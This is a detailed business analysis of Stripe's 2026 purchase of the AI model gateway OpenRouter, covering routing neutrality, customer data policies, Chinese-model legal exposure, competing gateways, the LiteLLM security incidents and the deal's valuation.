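Stripe was pursuing a much larger purchase that summer. In early July 2026, Stripe and Advent International offered $60.50 a share for PayPal, more than $53 billion in total, according to Reuters' *Stripe, Advent offer to buy PayPal for more than $53 bn* (2026). Banks had committed about $50 billion in financing, which makes it less likely that Stripe paid for OpenRouter mostly in stock to save cash for PayPal, although the two buyers would still have needed some money of their own.

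On 28 August, nine days after Stripe announced the OpenRouter deal, *Stripe-led group is reportedly abandoning its PayPal acquisition* (Dent, 2026) reported that Stripe and Advent were no longer pursuing PayPal. *Stripe and Advent Ditch $50 Billion PayPal Takeover Bid* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes an Axios report from the same day, which said the takeover would have been the largest fintech acquisition ever.

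PayPal would have expanded Stripe's existing business and added a payment account that many shoppers use, while OpenRouter took Stripe into a business where it had much less experience. By pursuing both at once, Stripe showed that it still saw room to grow in ordinary payments, despite what it told investors about the singularity. The PayPal offer was about seven times the reported price of OpenRouter, though Stripe would have shared the cost with Advent and the banks.

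## Can OpenRouter stay neutral, and who sees its customers' data?

OpenRouter's customers trust it to choose fairly among suppliers, some of which are also Stripe customers. OpenRouter promised in its statement on the sale to keep treating models equally, and wrote that this commitment "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company".

Outsiders can test that promise only if neutrality is clearly defined. A reasonable definition is that OpenRouter decides each provider's traffic, ranking and contract terms solely in the customer's interest. Under this definition, OpenRouter could send a provider more requests because the provider is fast, but not because it pays Stripe large processing fees.

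### What would enforce the promise?

A contract would be the strongest protection, but OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), its standard contract for large customers, has no clause on neutral routing. It dates from June, two months before the promise. Customers who had already signed can't easily rely on the blog post, because changes to the contract need both parties' signatures. Those who signed later can't easily rely on it either, because the contract replaces any earlier statements on the same subject.

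The contract offers some indirect protection. OpenRouter guarantees that the service will work as documented, and its documentation describes default routing as a comparison of what a good response would cost from each provider. Secretly favoring a provider would break that guarantee. But the customer could only demand a correction or, if OpenRouter didn't fix the problem within 60 days, leave with a partial refund of prepaid fees. OpenRouter can also change the documentation.

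Customers can request an audit once a year at their own expense, but it covers only the handling of personal data. They also agree not to try to discover the service's underlying algorithms. OpenRouter could arguably treat a systematic test for favoritism as a breach of this clause and end the contract immediately.

US law prohibits deceptive business practices, so a regulator could act if OpenRouter's public statements about routing proved false. In practice, the main safeguard is the risk of losing customers. An app can leave OpenRouter by changing a web address and a key. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) describes getting a DeepSeek model working through TrustedRouter, a competing service, in under 30 seconds. But customers leave only over problems they notice, and few would notice if biased routing added 3% to their bills.

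OpenRouter's usage shows no sign that developers are leaving in large numbers. Token volume kept growing through the autumn, but one DeepSeek model accounted for so much of it that the growth could hide the loss of smaller customers who care about neutrality. The Next Web named neutrality as the question the deal raises.

### Stripe's conflicts of interest

Stripe has a clear advantage as an owner because it doesn't train frontier models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell their own models and rent out servers that run other companies' models. If one of them owned OpenRouter, it would constantly have to choose between its own products and its competitors'. In Stripe's announcement, Atallah described both companies as builders of neutral infrastructure.

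The sale removed some smaller conflicts of interest. OpenRouter's shareholders had included Nvidia, which offers its Nemotron models on the service, and CapitalG, whose parent company Alphabet sells Gemini. Neither still owns a direct stake in OpenRouter. CapitalG has an indirect interest through its Stripe shares, but OpenRouter is only a small part of Stripe's value.

Stripe's payments business could give it a reason to favor some developers' models on OpenRouter, because its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model developer collects $20 billion a year through Stripe, and Stripe keeps 0.3% after paying banks and card networks. Stripe would keep $60 million a year, more than a third of Sacra's August estimate of OpenRouter's annualized revenue. If the developer threatened to move its payments elsewhere unless OpenRouter promoted its models, Stripe would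 have a reason to consider the demand. OpenRouter had no payments business to protect when it was independent. No evidence suggests that any developer has made such a threat.

Stripe's largest AI customers would gain little from biased provider routing, because most of their models are closed. OpenRouter could help them more through the Auto Router or the rankings. Biased provider routing would mainly help companies that run open-weight models, many of which are smaller and have less influence over Stripe.

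Another conflict of interest predates the sale. OpenRouter charges a percentage fee, so it earns more when a request costs more. According to its documentation, the new default routing can send a request to a faster provider that charges more. Many customers would want this, but if OpenRouter gave speed slightly too much weight, its fees would rise and customers would notice only the faster service.

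### How could outsiders detect favoritism?

Price lists no longer reveal how OpenRouter divides requests by default, so an outsider would have to run an experiment:

1. Choose an open-weight model and send the same requests to each of its providers, with failover turned off. Measure the price, speed and error rate.
2. Send more requests without naming a provider, and note which one answers. Start a new conversation each time, because follow-up requests tend to stay with the same provider.
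3. Look for a provider that gets far more requests than others with similar results.

Suppose two providers are equally good and should each get half of the requests, but OpenRouter gives one of them 55%. A tester would need about 800 requests for an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance at the usual 5% significance level. At 2,500 tokens each and $1 per million tokens, the requests would cost $2.

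The test is cheap to run, but the result would be hard to interpret because real providers are never equally good. OpenRouter compares providers partly by how often their caches work across all customers, which a tester can't see. A gap of five percentage points could easily come from better caching, so the test could reveal strong favoritism but probably not a slight bias.

Changes over time would be more revealing. If a provider signed a contract with Stripe and its share of traffic then jumped across several models, with no change in price or speed, customers would have good reason to be suspicious. Simply comparing traffic before and after the sale can't show whether the new owner caused a shift, because OpenRouter also replaced its default rule at around the time the sale closed. Nothing public suggests that Stripe asked for the new rule.

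OpenRouter could make outside checks much easier by publishing the measurements it uses for each provider and each provider's share of default traffic. An independent auditor could also inspect the routing code for any input related to Stripe's business. The companies' August announcements included neither step.

### The public rankings

OpenRouter's rankings influence how people see the AI market. Orrick's *OpenRouter to be Acquired by Stripe to Help Businesses Optimize Token Routing* (2026) calls them "a key source of industry data". In late August, Axios cited the rankings as evidence of a shift to open models. The five most popular models were all open, OpenAI and Google had one model each in the top ten, and Anthropic had none.

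A high ranking is also free advertising, so OpenRouter could favor a model by ranking it higher, without changing how it routes requests. In August, when its Auto Router still chose models by customer spending, inflating a model's spending figures would also have sent it more traffic.

False totals would be risky because suppliers keep their own records. A developer that is the only provider of its model can compare the number of tokens OpenRouter sent it with the public total. It can't check a competitor's total, but several suppliers could compare their records.

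OpenRouter could also favor a company without publishing false numbers, by changing what it counts. Cheap Chinese models do best in rankings by tokens, and Claude does better in rankings by spending. Making the spending table the default would help Anthropic, and OpenRouter could reasonably argue that spending is the better measure. Outsiders should therefore save copies of the rankings and watch for changes in the measure, the categories and the treatment of free models.

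### What does OpenRouter keep?

A gateway handles each prompt and answer, and records the model, number of tokens, cost and speed. The travel agency's prompts may contain passengers' names and booking numbers. The records don't include the prompts or answers, but a few months of them show how much the agency spends, which models it prefers and how fast it is growing.

The table combines the data rules that OpenRouter listed in early December with its August terms for uploaded files, as recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

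| Data | What OpenRouter does by default | Choices and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Does not store them | Customers can turn on private logs, or let OpenRouter use the text in return for a 1% discount |
| Records of requests | Stores them | Uses them for the rankings and the customer's own logs |
| A small sample of prompts | Sorts them by topic for the rankings | Stores the topics anonymously unless the customer shares data for the discount |
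| Uploaded files | Stores them until the customer deletes them or closes the account | Staff can open them only for support, legal demands or suspected violations |
| Suspected child sexual abuse material | May keep it for review and reporting | Customers can't opt out |

The sampling is broader than in the 2025 usage study, which relied on customers who had agreed to share their data. OpenRouter says it has never sold or licensed prompt data.

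The 1% discount is small for what the customer gives up. An agency that spends $1,575 a month on models would save $15.75 a month by letting OpenRouter use the agency's customers' conversations to improve OpenRouter's product.

OpenRouter promises in its documentation not to access or use private logs, which are meant for debugging, but its enterprise agreement gives it much broader rights. A customer that turns on prompt or chat logging grants OpenRouter a permanent license to use the text for business purposes, including selling it in anonymized form. The agreement describes anonymized text as text no longer associated with the customer or its account, so this clause doesn't require OpenRouter to remove people's names. Separate data protection terms in the agreement do limit how OpenRouter may use personal data. A large customer should ask OpenRouter to resolve the conflict between the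 documentation and the agreement in writing before turning on logging.

The terms for ordinary customers contain a similar license. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* records a revision on 7 July but describes the permissions as largely unchanged. The enterprise agreement supports this, since it already contained the license in June. On 28 July, OpenRouter added separate terms for private storage used in debugging and for temporary storage needed to process large requests.

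It also appears that only enterprise customers have a right to delete the records of their requests. According to an OpenRouter help page, activity logs cannot be deleted. But the enterprise agreement lets customers request the deletion of their data, which it defines to include the models and tokens they used.

### How zero-retention routing works

The provider also receives the prompt, so OpenRouter's own storage is only part of the risk. Customers can require zero data retention (ZDR) for a single request or their whole account, and OpenRouter then looks for providers that don't keep prompts or answers. Customers can't turn off an account-wide ZDR requirement for individual requests.

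Even when a customer turns on the basic zero data retention (ZDR) setting, OpenRouter may still use what it calls Safety Retention connections unless the customer also selects "ZDR only". On these connections, OpenRouter or the provider may keep any prompt and answer to prevent abuse, but not to train models. A provider could therefore keep passengers' messages from a travel agency that turned on only the basic setting.

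Even the stricter setting does not cover everything. OpenRouter still screens all requests for child sexual abuse material, and ZDR does not apply to outside tools such as web search. OpenRouter can't guarantee what happens on another company's servers. It says the data policy labels on its model pages reflect its best knowledge and are not a definitive source.

### What could Stripe learn?

Stripe could also learn a lot about a single customer from the view of both sides of the AI market that Forrester described. Suppose a startup collects $500,000 a month through Stripe and spends $350,000 on models through OpenRouter. From both figures, Stripe would know that the startup spends 70% of its revenue on inference. It could use this to help the startup cut costs, but also to decide whether to lend it money or how hard to bargain over fees.

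Model developers have a related worry because Stripe processes their payments and OpenRouter's records show which of their customers are moving to a competitor. OpenRouter's public rankings show the overall trend but don't name those customers.

OpenRouter's contracts allow some data sharing. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) allowed it to share personal data with affiliates and partners, and to transfer that data to a buyer. OpenRouter has revised the policy several times since then. Stripe became an affiliate when the sale closed.

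Enterprise customers have more protection. Their contract treats usage records as confidential and lets affiliates process personal data to help run the service. It gives Stripe no explicit right to use the records for its own lending or pricing. But the contract does not specify whether a parent company counts as a third party, and it caps OpenRouter's liability for a breach of confidentiality at $500,000.

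There is no public evidence that OpenRouter began sharing customer records with Stripe after the acquisition closed, but the available evidence is limited. ConductAtlas last captured the privacy policy on 21 October, almost three weeks before closing. Its latest copy of the terms of service, listed in *Platform fees are non-refundable*, is from 16 October. Both documents were dated 31 August, although OpenRouter had made a small change to the privacy policy in October about routing within Europe. In early December, OpenRouter still described prompt storage as off by default.

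Stripe has a commercial reason to combine the two companies' data. According to FinWave Japan, Stripe expects inference to become the largest operating cost of knowledge-intensive companies. Customers who choose Stripe's planned view of revenue and cost together will want their data combined. The concern is that neither company promised in August to keep other customers' records separate. A commitment to combine data only at a customer's request would address most of that concern.

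### Legal exposure from Chinese models

Chinese models handled more than half of OpenRouter's tokens in November. Asplund had earlier reported a sevenfold rise in their volume from March to August. But "Chinese model" refers to the developer, not to where the model runs. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, for example, lists several Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. When Amazon runs one of them, the prompt goes to Amazon's servers, not Alibaba's.

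Customers can exclude providers in China. Those on the Business and Enterprise plans can also send requests to a US address, and OpenRouter then keeps all processing of prompts and answers in the US. Without such settings, a request may go to a provider in China if it offers the best combination of price and speed. Customers have fewer providers to choose from with closed Chinese models, which only the developer and its partners can run.

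OpenRouter is a Delaware corporation, so US law applied to it before Stripe bought it. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that give Chinese companies access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. For health and financial data, the rule applies when the records cover more than 10,000 people. Prompts sent to a provider in China could fall under the rule if they contained enough of this data. Running Qwen on an American company's servers would usually avoid the problem.

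Lawmakers have proposed going further. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI in most cases. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology from China. The different kinds of restriction would affect OpenRouter very differently:

| Restriction | What OpenRouter would have to do |
|---|---|
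| Sensitive data may not go to providers in China | Send affected requests to providers elsewhere |
| Federal agencies may not use Chinese models | Block the models for those customers |
| American companies may not offer Chinese models at all | Remove the models, wherever they run |

Even a complete ban on Chinese models would probably reduce OpenRouter's revenue by much less than its token volume, because those models are cheap. In July, customers paid an estimated average of 93 cents per million tokens. If Chinese models handled half of the tokens at an average of 30 cents per million, they brought in about 16% of OpenRouter's fees. After a ban, some customers would switch to more expensive American models, on which OpenRouter earns more per token, and others would move to a foreign gateway that still offered the Chinese ones.

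Stripe has more to lose in a political dispute over China than OpenRouter did, because its main business depends on financial licenses and good relations with banks, so it might want to drop Chinese models before any law required it. If OpenRouter removed a legal and popular model to protect Stripe's payments business, it would break its promise of neutrality. Customers would notice the removal immediately, unlike a slight bias in routing.

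## Could rivals take OpenRouter's business?

Replacing OpenRouter is easy for most developers. OpenRouter and many competing gateways accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the travel agency's programmer could switch by changing the web address and the key, then checking the model names. Backup lists and data policies take longer to move because each gateway handles them differently.

If the agency moves to another full gateway, it keeps one bill and automatic failover. If it goes straight to Anthropic, it saves OpenRouter's 5.5% fee but loses both. It may also wait longer for new models, since The Next Web reports that big ones often appear on OpenRouter first.

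Most customers have little reason to make even this small effort. Customers were spending an estimated $2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter in July, and the company counted more than 10 million developers and companies as users in August. That is about $280 a year each, on which OpenRouter earns $14. Paying customers spend more than this average, because many accounts are probably idle or use only free models. Even so, an hour of a programmer's time may cost a typical paying customer more than a year of OpenRouter's fees, so rivals have the most to gain from winning large customers.

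### Who the rivals are

Frontier's *Rent the Models. Own the Rules* (2026), a buyers' guide from early November, profiles 56 companies and products in this market. The table gives an example of each main type.

| Type | Example | Launched | Price of routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Amazon Bedrock | 2023 | No separate gateway fee |
| Self-hosted gateway | LiteLLM | 2023 | Basic software is free, but the customer pays for servers and staff |
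| Developer platform | Vercel AI Gateway | August 2025 | No markup on tokens, by Vercel's launch terms |
| Spending management | Ramp's Router.com | August 2026 | Free through 2026 |
| Small independent | OrcaRouter | May 2026 | No markup |
| Model company | Anthropic, selling direct | 2023 | List price, or less for large commitments |

Most of these companies earn their money from something else, so they can afford to give routing away.

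Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply OpenRouter, but they also sell models from many developers directly through Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. OpenRouter's home page shows requests for Claude Opus 5 going to Anthropic, Google or Amazon. A company that buys Opus 5 directly from Amazon pays the same token price and avoids OpenRouter's fee. Large companies often already have a cloud contract, but Amazon won't send a failed request to Google, as OpenRouter can.

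Self-hosted gateways run on a company's own servers and use its own accounts with model providers. Kong sells one to large companies. Its chief executive, Augusto Marietti, told Asplund in *Augusto Marietti, CEO of Kong, on the end of tokenmaxxing* that it went from about 10 enterprise customers to about 100 in a year. About 90% of them use features that cut costs, such as sending simple prompts to cheaper models or reusing stored answers to common questions. Marietti compares OpenRouter to Costco and considers it a different business from his own. That distinction is convenient for Kong, but it is weaker for large customers because they could choose either.

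Developer platforms such as Vercel, which hosts websites, add routing to software that programmers already use. Databricks, which sells data software, offers a gateway for routing and controlling AI spending. The coding tool Cursor launched its router in July 2026 after training it on more than 600,000 real requests, according to Cobo's *Why OpenRouter Sold at Its Peak*. Cobo argues that Cursor can choose models better than a gateway because it has access to what the programmer is doing. But Cursor could buy the tokens through a gateway, so its router threatens OpenRouter's model routing more than its provider routing.

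Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software, may be the most direct challenger. It opened Router.com to the public on 19 August, the day Stripe announced the OpenRouter deal, after using the technology internally for three years. According to *Introducing Router.com*, Ramp offered new customers $26 of model credits and, until 18 September, half off OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At launch, The Stack (2026) reported that Ramp, valued at $44 billion, had not said what routing would cost after 2026.

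One of Ramp's methods saves money without changing the model. Some providers sell a discounted tier with less predictable delays. Ramp measures those delays and uses the discounted tier whenever it is as fast as the standard one. Ramp claims average savings of 40%, though Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* says Ramp's figure for its internal use is more than 25%.

Like Stripe, Ramp argues that it is neutral because it doesn't build models. Its advantage over Stripe is its data on what a business spends, which may be more useful than revenue data when employees use AI for internal work.

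OpenRouter did not cut its fees in response, and its total token volume kept growing, although it could have grown even if some large customers had left.

Small independent competitors include Requesty, Concentrate AI and TrustedRouter. *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that TrustedRouter, which encrypts requests end to end, closed a seed round in October. Semafor's *Startup Sapiom routes clients’ AI to lowest-cost tokens* reports that Sapiom, which has a few thousand customers, was raising $35 million as it launched a router. Continuum AI's *OrcaRouter Launches the Open LLM API Router* (2026) announced a free, open-source router with more than 100 models. All of them are much smaller than OpenRouter, but they show that entering the market costs little.

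Model companies also compete with OpenRouter. They offer tools for choosing among their own models, and they cut prices over the summer to win back customers. Axios reported in late August that average token costs had fallen sharply since mid-May. Lower prices for the best models give customers less reason to route work elsewhere. Meta was also reportedly building a router called Switchboard, perhaps to lower its own AI costs.

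### Why a large customer might leave

OpenRouter's fee grows with a customer's spending, but the work of running a gateway grows much more slowly. The table shows the fees under its standard terms, assuming spending is spread evenly over the year.

| Yearly spending on models | Fee when buying credits | Fee with own provider accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5,500 | $0 |
| $1 million | $55,000 | $35,000 |
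| $10 million | $550,000 | $485,000 |
| $50 million | $2.75 million | $2.49 million |

A company could employ two engineers at a full cost of $250,000 each and spend $50,000 on servers, for a total of $550,000. On those assumptions, running its own gateway saves money once its yearly spending exceeds $10 million. If one engineer is enough, the threshold falls to about $5.5 million.

Buying directly can save even more. *AI: Anthropic's Hard Cap vs OpenAI's Soft Touch* (Parekh, 2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, says Anthropic and OpenAI give discounts to large customers that commit to spending millions of dollars a year. A 10% discount on $10 million would save $1 million, almost twice OpenRouter's fee. The customer could keep the discount and still use OpenRouter with its own Anthropic or OpenAI account. But a customer that has committed $10 million to Anthropic has less reason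 to move work to other models.

These contracts can also create business for gateways. Parekh writes that Anthropic ends the discount when a customer reaches the limit in its contract, and the customer then has to negotiate a new agreement or pay more. A customer with a gateway could instead send the extra work to another company's model, and could mention that option in the negotiation.

OpenRouter can keep large customers by negotiating lower fees. At 2%, for example, the $10 million customer would pay $200,000, less than the cost of one engineer, but OpenRouter would give up almost two thirds of its standard fee. If half of all inference spend came from customers who negotiated 2%, and the rest stayed at 5%, the average take rate would fall to 3.5%. July's annualized revenue of about $140 million would have been about $98 million. So competition could hurt OpenRouter considerably even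 if no large customer left. No public figures show how much of its business comes from large customers.

### Upkeep and the LiteLLM breach

OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, argues that companies underestimate the work of running a gateway. He told Goldman (2026), in *Why every company wants an AI model router right now*, that it requires constant monitoring of thousands of connections to models, quick responses to outages and regular checks of providers' data policies. Clark has an interest in discouraging customers from building their own gateways, but LiteLLM's incident reports support his argument.

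For six days in July 2026, a LiteLLM bug disrupted caching for some customers who ran Claude Code through Amazon. The share of text they could reuse from the cache fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and their daily spending doubled or tripled, according to LiteLLM (2026). The answers were still correct, so customers could notice the problem only in their cache statistics and bills. A company that normally spends $10 million a year this way would have spent about $164,000 extra if its costs had doubled for six days.

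Security is a larger concern, because a gateway often holds the keys to all of a company's model accounts. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's account of the attack, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The attackers probably obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through a compromised security tool that the company used.

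LiteLLM replaced the credentials, paused new releases and brought in Google's security firm Mandiant. It found no sign of tampering in its previous 20 versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the first clean new version to 30 March.

Forty minutes was enough to do widespread damage, probably because many companies' systems download new versions automatically. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, counts more than 2,500 affected organizations and 434,000 automated software pipelines. The attackers did not necessarily steal data from every organization. The best-known victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models. According to Asplund, the attackers allegedly took 1 terabyte of Mercor's source code and 3 terabytes of customer data.

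LiteLLM tightened its security afterwards, but on 21 October its own release system published another malicious version, which could steal credentials. LiteLLM withdrew it the same day. The incident did not affect customers using the private enterprise edition.

Asplund expects such attacks to push customers towards trusted services that run the gateway for them, which would help OpenRouter. But some of LiteLLM's worried customers looked for a different self-hosted product. Marietti told Asplund that Kong received about 50 inquiries in the week after the March breach. OpenRouter is also an attractive target, because one successful attack could expose many customers. A company that runs its own gateway can at least wait a few days before installing a new version.

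### Could a rival copy OpenRouter's advantages?

OpenRouter described itself in August as the largest model marketplace and gateway. Its volume helps it measure how well providers perform, but a rival could do this with much less traffic.

To measure a provider's 2% failure rate to within half a percentage point, a gateway needs about 3,000 requests. Collecting them in 30 seconds takes 100 requests a second, or about 22 billion tokens a day at 2,500 tokens per request. OpenRouter handled about 30 trillion tokens a day in November, enough for more than a thousand such measurements at once if the traffic were evenly spread. A rival with 2 trillion a day could manage about 90, which would cover the main providers of the most popular models. A gateway needs only a few dozen requests to detect a serious outage, such as half of requests failing.

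Volume matters more for rarely used models and small providers, because a smaller gateway would have too little traffic to measure them quickly. Unlike most of the small independents, Ramp could become large enough to compete on volume, since its internal router handles trillions of tokens a day, according to Sacra's note.

Competitors can also use some of OpenRouter's performance data, because the company publishes usage rankings and figures on models' price and speed. Its unpublished records show whether a provider responded and how long the answer took, but usually not whether the answer was good. Cursor can see whether a programmer keeps the code a model wrote, which is better evidence for choosing a model. OpenRouter's data is most useful for comparing providers of the same model.

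Offering a model as soon as its developer releases it is the easier part of early access for rivals to copy. Once a model is available through a public API, any gateway can connect to it, subject to the developer's terms. LiteLLM, for example, announced "Day 0" support for Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and for GPT-5.5 on 24 April.

OpenRouter also gets access to some models before release. In April 2025, OpenAI tested an early version of GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter under the name Quasar Alpha. Model developers want many users to test a model on real work, and OpenRouter has more such users than its small competitors do. Little-known developers can also find customers among them. This appeal to developers is probably OpenRouter's most durable advantage, because a rival would have to attract the users first. Still, developers can test or sell a model through several gateways at once.

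### What if a leading lab stopped selling through gateways?

OpenRouter can't run closed models such as Claude and GPT without their developers' permission. Losing Anthropic's models would be especially serious because OpenRouter's customers often use them for expensive work.

If Anthropic's models accounted for 30% of inference spend and Anthropic withdrew them, OpenRouter would lose about $42 million of July's $140 million in annualized revenue. If customers who wanted all their models in one place then took a third of the remaining business elsewhere, the loss would rise to about $75 million, more than half the total. OpenRouter might still offer Claude through Amazon or Google, or to customers with their own Anthropic accounts, but Anthropic could try to restrict those routes too.

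A lab that left OpenRouter by itself would also risk losing customers. Some would open an account with the lab, but others would change the model's name in their code to a competitor's. Gateways also bring labs new users, as Matan Grinberg of the routing company Factory pointed out to Axios. But all the suppliers on OpenRouter together shared about $2.8 billion a year in July, so a leading lab could probably afford to lose its part. It might accept the loss to stop customers from comparing its prices with those of cheaper models on every request.

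No leading lab is known to have banned gateways outright, but Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their rules in 2026:

| In force | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Claude subscriptions no longer power outside agent tools such as OpenClaw |
| 12 November | Anthropic | Clarified that its regional limits cover companies with majority owners in unsupported regions |
| 20 November | OpenAI | Services that give others direct access to its models need its approval |

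The April change did not restrict resale. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explains that customers could still use Claude in outside tools if they paid for their use, for example through Anthropic's API. The change may even have helped OpenRouter, since people who had to pay by the token could buy their tokens there.

Anthropic's November change is more of a burden. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the limits also apply to companies controlled by people in an unsupported region. A gateway with millions of customers may know where they pay from but not who owns them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use Claude through "authorized resellers", so buying from a gateway does not exempt customers.

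OpenAI's rule affects gateways most directly. Its examples of services that need approval include model routers and AI gateways, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). Approved services must match OpenAI's safeguards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement. An app that only uses a model for its own features, like the travel agency's, doesn't need approval. A company that runs LiteLLM for its own products probably doesn't either, which gives self-hosted gateways a small advantage.

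Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) ("OpenAI co-opts Justin Sun") explains the rule partly by the spread of unofficial resellers. Some use pools of cheaply obtained accounts to sell access for 5% to 30% of the official price. In one audit of unofficial resellers, 45.83% of model identity tests failed. These figures are not evidence about OpenRouter. Huxiu's example is b.ai, a gateway founded by crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun. It has more than 2 million users and accepts anonymous payments, and it would have to change substantially or give up OpenAI's models.

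Huxiu thinks OpenAI chose to require approval for gateways rather than ban them because they reach customers it can't easily serve and can help it catch people who use its models' answers to train competing ones. Huxiu also suggests that the rule could protect OpenRouter from smaller rivals. That seems plausible, because OpenRouter and Stripe can afford compliance staff. But no public list of approved gateways has been found, and OpenAI now has a formal way to refuse or remove a gateway that sends too many OpenAI customers elsewhere.

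Restrictions by one lab can also increase demand for gateways. Florian Douetteau of the software company Dataiku told Goldman that limits on access to Anthropic's Fable model led large companies to reconsider relying on a single supplier. One Fortune 500 technology chief had learned late on a Friday that a model behind an important process might be gone by Monday. A gateway would have let him switch to another model over the weekend, but it could not have restored his access to Fable.

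## Was the price reasonable?

Stripe agreed to pay more than $7 billion, and probably at least $7.5 billion, for a company with about $160 million in annualized revenue. OpenRouter's 2026 profit is far too small to justify that price, so Stripe was paying for expected growth.

### Why the published multiples differ

OpenRouter's revenue multiple, which is its price divided by its annualized revenue, ranges from 47 to 150 depending on which price and which month's revenue are used. The revenue figures below are Sacra's estimates.

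| Price | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $7.5 billion | $50 million (March) | 150 |
| $10 billion | $140 million (July) | 71 |
| $7.5 billion | $140 million (July) | 54 |
| $8 billion | $160 million (August) | 50 |
| $7.5 billion | $160 million (August) | 47 |

The best-known estimate puts the price at about 70 times OpenRouter's annual revenue. The Information reported this multiple in July, and PYMNTS used it in the headline *Stripe’s OpenRouter Bid 70 Times Company’s Annual Revenue*. It assumes the $10 billion price that circulated that month, before the agreement. In *Stripe Acquires OpenRouter*, Boyton, the head of a deal advisory firm, combines four reported prices with revenue of $110 million to $170 million and gets multiples from 41 to 91.

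The multiple of 47 is the most useful because its price and revenue come from the same month. The multiple of 150 uses revenue from five months before the deal, when OpenRouter was less than a third of its August size.

Even 47 times annual revenue is a very high price. Stripe's own valuation of $159 billion in February was about 23 times its 2025 net revenue, which Boyton, citing The Information, puts at $6.8 billion. If serving customers took 28.5% of OpenRouter's revenue in August, as it did in July, OpenRouter had about $114 million a year left, and the price was 66 times that.

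The price was also 5.8 times the $1.3 billion valuation in OpenRouter's last funding round. Boyton dates that round to May, when OpenRouter announced it, but Menlo Ventures, which took part, wrote that it was done in February. The date matters because OpenRouter was growing fast. The revenue figures below are calculated from Sacra's estimates for nearby months.

| If investors set the valuation in | Annualized revenue then | Multiple then | Revenue growth by August |
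|---|---|---|---|
| February | $36 million | 36 | 4.4-fold |
| May | $83 million | 16 | 1.9-fold |

Revenue growth explains most of the increase in price since February, as the price-to-revenue multiple rose only from 36 to 47. Since May, revenue has roughly doubled while the multiple has tripled.

A buyer of a whole company often pays more per share than an investor buying a small stake, because the buyer gains control. Boyton adds that investors in a funding round usually get preferred shares, which offer some protection if the company does badly. These differences could easily explain a rise from 36 to 47, but probably not a tripling in three months. On either date, the investors had presumably already paid for some of the growth they expected, so Stripe's price makes sense only if OpenRouter grew faster than they expected or had better prospects by August.

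### How much does OpenRouter have to grow?

Sacra estimates that OpenRouter's revenue grew 14% in August. If it kept growing at that monthly rate for a year, it would reach about $770 million, and the $7.5 billion price would be less than 10 times revenue. If it grew 5% a month instead, it would reach $287 million, and the price would be 26 times revenue.

These calculations assume that OpenRouter still keeps 5% of inference spend, but competition could lower that share. The table shows annualized revenue in August 2027 at three take rates, with the multiple in brackets.

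| Monthly growth in spend | Yearly inference spend | Revenue at 5% | Revenue at 3.5% | Revenue at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.2 billion | $160 million (47) | $112 million (67) | $64 million (117) |
| 5% | $5.7 billion | $287 million (26) | $201 million (37) | $115 million (65) |
| 14% | $15.4 billion | $771 million (10) | $540 million (14) | $308 million (24) |

If the take rate fell from 5% to 2%, OpenRouter would lose most of the benefit of faster growth. It would earn about as much from $15.4 billion of spend at 2% as from $5.7 billion at 5%. The two risks are connected, because the customers who add the most spend are best able to demand a discount.

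OpenRouter's growth from March to July is a poor basis for a forecast. It averaged 29% a month, according to Sacra, and at that rate revenue would reach $3.4 billion in a year. Customers would then have to spend $68 billion through OpenRouter, 21 times as much as in August.

A 10% annual return on $7.5 billion would require $750 million in profit a year. According to figures Boyton cites, in 2025 Stripe turned about 47% of its net revenue into free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. If OpenRouter could turn half of its revenue into profit, it would need $1.5 billion of revenue a year. At a 5% take rate, that would require $30 billion of annual inference spend, about nine times the August level. At 2%, it would require $75 billion.

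Spend on OpenRouter would reach $30 billion in about 17 months if it grew 14% a month, and in almost four years if it grew 5% a month. The target rises with time, because later profits have to make up for the years when Stripe earned less than 10%.

### Can usage outgrow falling prices?

OpenRouter's revenue depends on three things:

revenue = take rate × average price per token × number of tokens

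The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, found a fall of about 5- to 10-fold a year.

If the average token price on OpenRouter fell 13-fold in a year, customers would have to use 13 times as many tokens just to keep OpenRouter's revenue level, which means growth of about 24% a month. The table shows the factor by which token volume would have to grow in a year if the take rate stayed constant.

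| Average price after a year | Revenue stays at $160 million | Revenue reaches $287 million | Revenue reaches $771 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Half | 2 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| A fifth | 5 | 9 | 24 |
| A thirteenth | 13 | 23 | 63 |

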